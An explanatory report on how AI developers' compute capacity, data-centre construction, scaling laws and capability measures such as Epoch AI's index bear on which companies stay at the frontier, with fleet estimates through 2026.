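# How compute capacity and data-centre construction affect which AI developers stay at the frontier

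## What frontier developers use compute for, and how their standing is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models, which are very large mathematical functions. During training, a computer adjusts a model's numerical settings, called parameters. A handful of companies build the most capable models. The *frontier* is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Reaching it takes a great deal of *compute*, the calculation that AI chips perform, and compute is expensive. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading AI companies*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

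These are the main developers in December 2026, with their public models:

- Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2
- OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: Gemini 4
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: the Muse models
- SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX and formerly the separate company xAI: the Grok models
- Chinese developers: Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax

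### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia sells the most widely used ones, Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium. Engineers wire thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on a single job, and house clusters in data centres, which supply power and cooling. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city, and some have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

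Two fleets of chips with the same arithmetic speed can be suited to different work, because the connections between chips also matter. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025), an online essay, describes groups of chips with connections so fast that each group can act as one very large chip. Nvidia's H100 chips form such groups of only eight, which is too small for many of the frontier models of 2025, and a model split across several groups generates text much more slowly.

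The usual unit for comparing fleets, the H100-equivalent (H100e), leaves this out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e.

### Three uses of one fleet

A developer divides its fleet among research experiments, training runs and inference.

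A training run produces one model. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Inference means running a trained model, whether for paying customers or for the developer's own staff. Training and inference overlap, because RL consists largely of running the model to generate the many attempts it learns from.

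Experiments are the least visible use of compute and the largest within research and development. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which 9.6% paid for the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on smaller-scale trials, generating artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Filings from MiniMax and Z.ai's Hong Kong stock exchange listings in January 2026 allowed a similar calculation. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

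These percentages rest on assumed chip prices and utilisation, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models. They also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Even so, the cost of one training run, which news reports often quote, is a poor guide to the cost of developing a frontier model. A developer that already knows what worked elsewhere could skip much of the exploration and put more of its compute into the final run. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, and Epoch AI draws no firm conclusion from three companies.

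A chip cannot serve customers and run experiments at the same time, so developers have to divide their compute between serving customers, which brings in the revenue to buy more chips, and running experiments, which produces the methods for the next model. Epoch AI points out that developers with less compute find it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. Their managers can only choose which of these to limit most.

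### The scaling relation

Developers commit large sums to pretraining partly because they can predict its results. They predict *loss*, a measure of how badly a model guesses text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 1.39 for one quarter. The model's overall loss is the average of this value across every token in the test text. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity.

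As a developer spends more compute on training, loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly a power law:

loss = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The relation is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* describes how developers train a series of small models, fit the line, and extend it to the size of the planned model before they commit a cluster to that model for a year.

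The returns diminish because α is small. Early studies of language models found values close to 0.05. At α = 0.05, doubling the compute cuts loss by about 3.4%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much compute. Each further tenfold increase gives the same percentage reduction of a smaller loss, and requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before. Better methods and data lower the loss at any given amount of compute.

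Even a small fall in loss may be valuable, since loss has tracked practical ability surprisingly well. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's previously secret record of its loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should compare themselves on this measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

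Under the power law, steady growth in compute would produce a curve that slowly flattens, not such a bend. Either compute per model began to grow much faster, or methods improved, or both. The published chart doesn't show which, because it plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training operations. The test sample was also small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

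### How to measure a lag

Most comparisons between developers start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. Benchmarks become less useful over time, because a test no longer separates the best models once they get nearly everything right, and because developers can tune their models to a well-known test.

Combined indices get round part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one scale by fitting an S-shaped curve to each. In outline:

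expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(E − d)))

E is the model's index value, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. The statistical fit estimates all of these together from overlapping results, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get an index value. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

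Points become more meaningful as time. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI finds, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. So:

months behind = 12 × (gap in points) / 14

SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scored 153.9 when it came out in July 2026, 8.6 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. By the formula, that gap is a little over seven months. Counting from the date the frontier first passed 153.9 gives nearly the same answer, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro did so in December 2025. The two methods give different answers when progress comes in jumps. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 11.6 points behind in April 2025, or ten months by the formula, but OpenAI had passed its score only about seven months earlier.

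Small lags are hard to detect. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three months of progress in either direction.

METR instead measures a model's 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months. Epoch AI's index is consistent with that rate. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

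Both measures are weighted towards work that a program can check, and models are becoming too capable for either to measure well. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

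Pretraining loss has no such ceiling, which is part of its appeal, but it has a major weakness as a way to rank developers because it does not depend on the RL stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Loss also varies with the test text and with how a model splits text into tokens, so figures from two companies may not be comparable.

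The ranking of developers can change with the measure used. In Epoch AI's scores up to 2 August 2026, Anthropic's best model scored highest at 162.5, with OpenAI's well within the margin of error at 161.7. Moonshot and Alibaba came next, and Google was fifth with 154.6. In the same data, OpenAI had set ten new records since September 2024, Google two and Anthropic one. Developers can also be compared by how fast they are improving. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes by a pseudonymous writer, argued in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had sped up only in late 2025 and was now faster than OpenAI's.

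Google ranked fifth largely because of timing. Its best score dated from February, its later entries came from its smaller Flash and Gemma lines, and it had not yet released Gemini 4. The two leaders stayed close in the next generation. In mid-November, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

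The measured gap between models also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, four months behind closed ones in June. In October, Epoch AI put them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

### What "frontier-competitive" means

A developer is *frontier-competitive* if it can release models at the frontier or within a few months of it, and can keep doing so with each new generation. "A few months" can reasonably mean at most about six. A three-month lag corresponds to 3.5 points on the index, and a six-month lag to 7. By that reading, Grok 4.5 was just outside the range at its release.

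A developer can be close to the frontier with much less revenue than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 only four to five months behind the leader. Revenue pays for chips, but it depends on products, prices and customers as well as model quality.

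Owning the most chips does not guarantee a lead either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta as probably the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, "though not necessarily the leaders in model quality". A parent company's chips may also be unavailable to its laboratory. Google, for example, rents many of its chips to other firms and uses others for products outside frontier AI.

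The second half of the definition excludes developers that are relying on a past success. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored one point below the best public model at the time. For Llama 4 Maverick, released nine months later, the gap was nearly twelve points. Meta had been at the frontier, or close to it, but could not repeat that with its next generation of models.

### Public models and internal ones

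Indices and time horizons mostly cover models that the public can use, but developers have stronger ones. Staff test a model for weeks or months before its release, and a company may keep it for its own use or sell a restricted version. OpenAI's loss record includes an unreleased model, and Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the public version of a model called Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (12 June 2026).

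Outsiders can rarely tell how wide the gap is. METR's staff saw internal evidence at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. One graph in the assessment did include unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader's notes on an online forum, identifies two with the same dates as public models that scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. dprkay took each unreleased model and its public counterpart to be versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the comparison shows what Anthropic gained by holding back a better version, not how far ahead its next model was.

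A ranking of public models reflects release policy as well as capability. If two developers finish equally good models on the same day but one releases three months after the other, the later one will look three months behind on every public index. A ranking can also hide the lead of a developer that has a better model it hasn't released. That lead matters a good deal, because the developer's researchers can use the unreleased model to help build its successor.

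## How much capacity each developer has: owned, rented, allocated and promised

A news report about a developer's compute may refer to any of five quantities:

- chips that a company owns
- chips that a developer rents from the cloud company that owns them
- chips that a parent company allocates to its own AI laboratory
- capacity that a developer has contracted for but that nobody has finished building
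- capacity that is working and drawing power today

Only working chips can train or run a model, and for that purpose it makes little difference who owns them. The largest numbers in the news often refer to ownership or future construction, so they can be several times higher than the capacity a developer can use at the time.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI counts a chip that Anthropic rents from Google as Google's, so a ranking by ownership leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of the two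 highest-scoring models. Anthropic may own more in future, since *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it plans to set up its own data centres.

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that their parent companies own, but share them with the parents' other products and customers. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but Meta's AI laboratory probably had access to about 1 million.

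### Promised capacity

In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That is more than five times the capacity of all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI told investors that it had "identified" over 8 GW and was planning 30 GW by 2030, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. These figures are less firm than a signed lease.

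Contracts also tend to state a maximum. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon that month was for up to 5 GW, but Anthropic expected only about 1 GW to be working by the end of 2026. Some promised capacity may never arrive. Anthropic has $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). In November OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for 2027 after candidates who favour restricting data centres won US elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

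### Sold chips, working chips and three kinds of power

A chip that a company has bought may not be in use yet, because it must first be assembled into a server, shipped and installed. CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 chips waited months longer because the racks overheated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the group estimates each developer's compute, allows for a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to use. Because sales are growing so fast, this delay makes a large difference to the estimates. At the end of 2025, Google had about 5 million H100e of chips by Epoch AI's count of sales, but only about 3.4 million of that was probably running.

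Gigawatts can be just as ambiguous. A figure may refer to the rated power of the chips, the power drawn by all the computing equipment, including servers and networking (the IT power), or the power drawn by the whole data centre, including cooling and other overheads. That last total is roughly twice the rated power of the chips, so two reports can give very different numbers for the same building and both be right. Almost all of these figures are for maximum draw, so they don't show how many chips are idle on a given day, and Epoch AI doesn't try to estimate that.

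### Epoch AI's estimates

Developers rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute from power disclosures, spending, financial filings and its own study of large data centres. Its model randomly draws a value for every input from a range of plausible values, calculates the developer's compute, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the median of the results, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

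These are the estimates in millions of H100e:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

The intervals are too wide to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more capacity. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, but Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had more than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

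SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because nearly all of its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has published details of both. The main uncertainty is whether any of a further 110,000 chips were operating by 31 December, which Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance. Epoch AI's September announcement of the estimates, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), gave a slightly lower median of 615,000.

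### From power to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total power over several years. Its year-end totals were 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that these figures are IT power. If they include cooling and other overheads, the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

The next step depends on which chips the power is running. An H100 and its share of the server and network equipment need about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt supports about 690 of them. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, which gives about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling at about that time. The resulting fleet averages roughly 890 H100e per megawatt. The model also raises the 1.9 GW slightly, to a median of 1.95 GW, to allow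 for error in OpenAI's own number:

1,950 MW × 890 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

Compute grows faster than electrical power because newer chips do more per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's electrical power rose 9.5-fold, while its compute rose about 17-fold.

OpenAI's spending provides a check on the power-based estimate. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives about 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000.

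Anthropic's fleet takes an extra step, since it mixes Nvidia chips with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. The TPUs and Nvidia chips are about equally efficient, at roughly 980 H100e per megawatt. Trainium2 manages about 750. If Anthropic had 1.4 GW and half of it was Trainium2, then:

(700 MW × 750) + (700 MW × 980) = 525,000 + 686,000 ≈ 1.21 million H100e

Epoch AI's median is slightly lower, at 1.19 million, because its model has marginally less power and marginally more Trainium2.

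Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, so the exact mix of chips matters fairly little. The power figure is the estimate's main weakness. It comes from OpenAI's memo to its investors, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which argued that Anthropic was well behind. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate its rival's capacity, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

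Anthropic's total is unlikely to be much lower, given what is known about Amazon's data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic probably also had most or all of a Mississippi site with another 200,000. By April 2026 Anthropic was using over one million Trainium2 chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures for that chip, one million would provide about 660,000 H100e and require about 0.87 GW, excluding the TPUs and Nvidia chips that Anthropic also rents.

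### When power and spending disagree

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but its power at the end of the year was about 74% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had paid as much per chip as OpenAI, its spending would imply about 730,000 H100e, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

Timing may explain part of the gap. A year's bill reflects the average fleet over that year, while the power figure is for the end of December, so a developer that added most of its chips in the autumn would have a small bill relative to its year-end fleet. Anthropic's chips were probably also cheaper. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, estimates that running Google's TPUv7 for an hour costs 44% less than running a GB200, and the two are about equally fast. The 1.4 GW figure may also be too high.

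The two companies' compute bills are harder to compare because they cover different things. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales. OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which may have equalled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Treating this compute the same way for both companies would widen the difference in spending, so the accounting can't explain the mismatch.

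In 2026 spending has begun to overstate capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including about $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs more than the same capacity under a long contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but some of Anthropic's increase comes from paying more per chip.

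### Why Google and Meta are the least certain

The top of the interval is about 2.5 times the bottom for Google DeepMind, 2.7 times for Meta Superintelligence Labs and less than 1.8 times for OpenAI. Epoch AI has reasonable estimates of how many chips Google and Meta own, but no reliable figure for how each company divides them.

Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. It is unclear whether this is half of the chips, the power or the money. Nor does the other half all belong to DeepMind, since Google also needs chips for search, advertising, maps and translation. Some of the cloud half does count as DeepMind's, because Google Cloud includes most business use of Gemini. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate DeepMind's share of each half. Its median guesses are 35% of the cloud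 half and 57% of the rest:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

That is very close to the model's median of 1.58 million. But DeepMind's share of the cloud half could be anywhere from 20% to 61%, and its share of the rest from 40% to 81%.

The evidence is indirect, but DeepMind may well have had as much compute for research as OpenAI in 2025, or more. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion that year on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, but it pays much more for each chip than Google does. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If half went to Google Cloud and 40% to training, only a tenth would be left for search, advertising and consumer use of Gemini.

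Meta's problem is similar. It uses large AI models to choose the posts and advertisements shown on Facebook and Instagram, which support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to this core business. Industry commentators on a podcast put the recommendation systems' share of Meta's chips at 50–60%, while SemiAnalysis assigned about half of the chips Meta added in 2025 to the AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at 33–80% and describes its reasoning as "vibe-sy". With about 1.7 million H100e running, a share of roughly half gives the laboratory about 890,000. Rented chips probably added about 90,000 more.

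Google and Meta can also change these numbers by reassigning existing chips. If Google moved a tenth of its working chips to DeepMind, the laboratory would gain about 340,000 H100e, more than half of SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and outsiders might not find out for months.

### Capacity during 2026

Epoch AI has no full set of estimates for 2026 yet, but all the available figures point to rapid growth. OpenAI expected its compute bill for 2026 to reach $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure, according to court testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of the year. That would roughly triple OpenAI's power and, with newer chips, roughly quadruple its compute, to about 7 million H100e.

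Forecasts of Anthropic's capacity have risen. In its April memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7–8 GW a year later. By October the forecasts were 5 GW and 9.5 GW, with over 15 GW in 2028, according to *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026), an essay that draws on reporting by The Information. If Anthropic reaches 5 GW this year, the large lead that OpenAI described to investors in April will have shrunk considerably or disappeared.

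SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents at its two Memphis sites in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of these were available to SpaceXAI after SpaceX rented one of the sites to Anthropic.

### The leading developers' share of the world's compute

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. The median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. The longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, so the five developers' share would still be slightly below half. Most of the remainder probably goes to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and to recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics.

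This has allowed the leading developers to grow faster than the chip industry. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total about tripled in 2025. To show how long such a difference can last, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, slightly above their likely share at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, their share grows by a third each year:

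share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two companies' combined share would reach 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% (which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%) after five. It would pass 100% before the end of the sixth year, which is impossible, so before then either the two companies' growth has to slow down or the world's has to speed up. If other leading developers grow as fast, the limit comes sooner, because the five together would start from 38% and use every AI chip in the world in under three and a half years.

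The timetable is shorter on more recent data. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued and the two developers still quadrupled their compute annually, their share of the total would rise from 20% to 80% in a little over three years. But world growth may pick up again. Epoch AI found only weak signs of a further slowdown in new capacity, and these may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which only recently started shipping. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

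H100-equivalents also understate some of the growth because they count only peak speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year.

Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even as chips get cheaper for the same performance. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would bring that to $4 trillion in 2029, or close to 4% of current world output, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

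AI progress would continue if compute growth slowed. Even with flat spending, companies would add new chips every year, each generation would be faster than the last, and researchers would keep finding better methods. But competition between developers would change. OpenAI and Anthropic can still expand by outbidding companies outside the leading group for chips, although many of those chips are committed under long contracts. Demand from the two developers has probably contributed to a rise of about 30% in rental prices in 2026. Once few chips are left outside the leading group, one leading developer can grow faster than the total supply only if another grows more slowly.

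## The argument that compute determines who stays at the frontier

The case for compute as the deciding factor runs as follows:

1. The capability of a frontier model depends mainly on the compute spent on training it.
2. Better methods cannot make up for a large shortfall in compute.
3. Researchers need large amounts of compute to discover better methods.
4. A developer whose capacity does not grow quickly therefore falls behind.

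The conclusion also depends on rivals continuing to expand, as they have so far. If growth slowed across the whole industry, a slow-growing developer could stay at the frontier.

### How much of a model's capability comes from compute

The most direct evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. The three MIT researchers gathered data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, which they calculated as six operations per parameter per token of training data. Then they fitted this equation:

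ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is the training compute. δ depends only on the release date and captures progress that all developers shared. ν is the developer's own advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title, and ε is the remainder, which is specific to the model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%.

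Their estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. For a model that scores 50%:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.789)) ≈ 69%

Twice the compute adds only 0.789 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.24, which moves the score from 50% to about 56%.

To see what drives the frontier, the researchers compared the best model from the first part of their study period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, which they summarise as 80–90%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute and scored 84.6%, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The extra compute added 2.9, more than the whole rise, while shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient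 relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

The relation between compute and performance is much weaker across the full set of 809 models, where compute explains 32% of the differences in performance. Among models from major developers, it explains 45%. Developer effects explain 14–18%. Compute, date and developer together leave nearly half of the variation in the full set unexplained. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match the performance of one at the 90th percentile.

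These results are consistent because the frontier comparison covers a wide range of compute. When one model has 5,000 times the compute of another, little else matters. But the chip fleets of the five leading developers differed by less than a factor of three at the end of 2025. By the same equation, three times the compute raises a 50% score to 59%, while a 41-fold difference in efficiency raises it to 78%. So between developers of similar size, how efficiently each trains a particular model can easily matter more than how many chips it has. The 41-fold figure probably exaggerates the effect of efficiency, since it includes small and specialised models as well as flagships.

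There is also some sign that compute matters less at the top. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers, β fell to 0.467. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5-point rise between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which is still most of the rise but leaves more that methods could explain.

The training compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 are outside estimates, although the pattern held when the researchers removed the models with the least certain figures. They relied mainly on one benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute accounted for 73–75% of frontier performance, and the efficiency gap within companies was 186-fold. They also left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, frontier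 progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor.

That omission is more serious now than it was in March 2025. OpenAI's own loss record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, which is everything after pretraining, including RL. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in capabilities to about when developers began using more RL and letting models reason at length. An index based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

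Pretraining compute therefore cannot explain who led during those years. Total compute still might, because reinforcement learning and generating long answers use a lot of it. But developers don't publish how much compute they use at each stage, so nobody can repeat the 809-model analysis for the current generation.

### Whether better methods can make up a shortfall

Over the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, methods that all developers shared made training 7.5 times as efficient, while compute increased 5,000-fold. Methods made much more difference below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold. A developer with few chips can therefore reach a level that the leaders passed some time ago. Catching up with the leaders is much harder, because they can use the same methods on more chips.

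The data show no clear case of a leading developer winning with methods that it keeps secret, though this remains possible. The estimated coefficients imply that Anthropic used its compute about 9 times as efficiently as small developers did, OpenAI about 10 times and xAI (now SpaceXAI) about 13 times. The error ranges are so wide that neither these advantages nor the differences between them are statistically significant.

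Reasoning models are a better example of a method that changed the ranking. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and that each company took the lead after speeding up. Both speed-ups may have come from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. If so, the method gave OpenAI an advantage for about a year, until a rival with less compute caught up by using it too.

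*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though with much higher inference costs. A gain of that size would make up for a far larger compute shortfall than any of the five leading developers has.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that gains from new methods are usually bigger for developers with more compute. They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if the method matches an old one with a tenth of the compute. Earlier research had put the total gain from all methods between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this by training small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and adding or removing improvements. The improvements they tested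 had a combined gain of only 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

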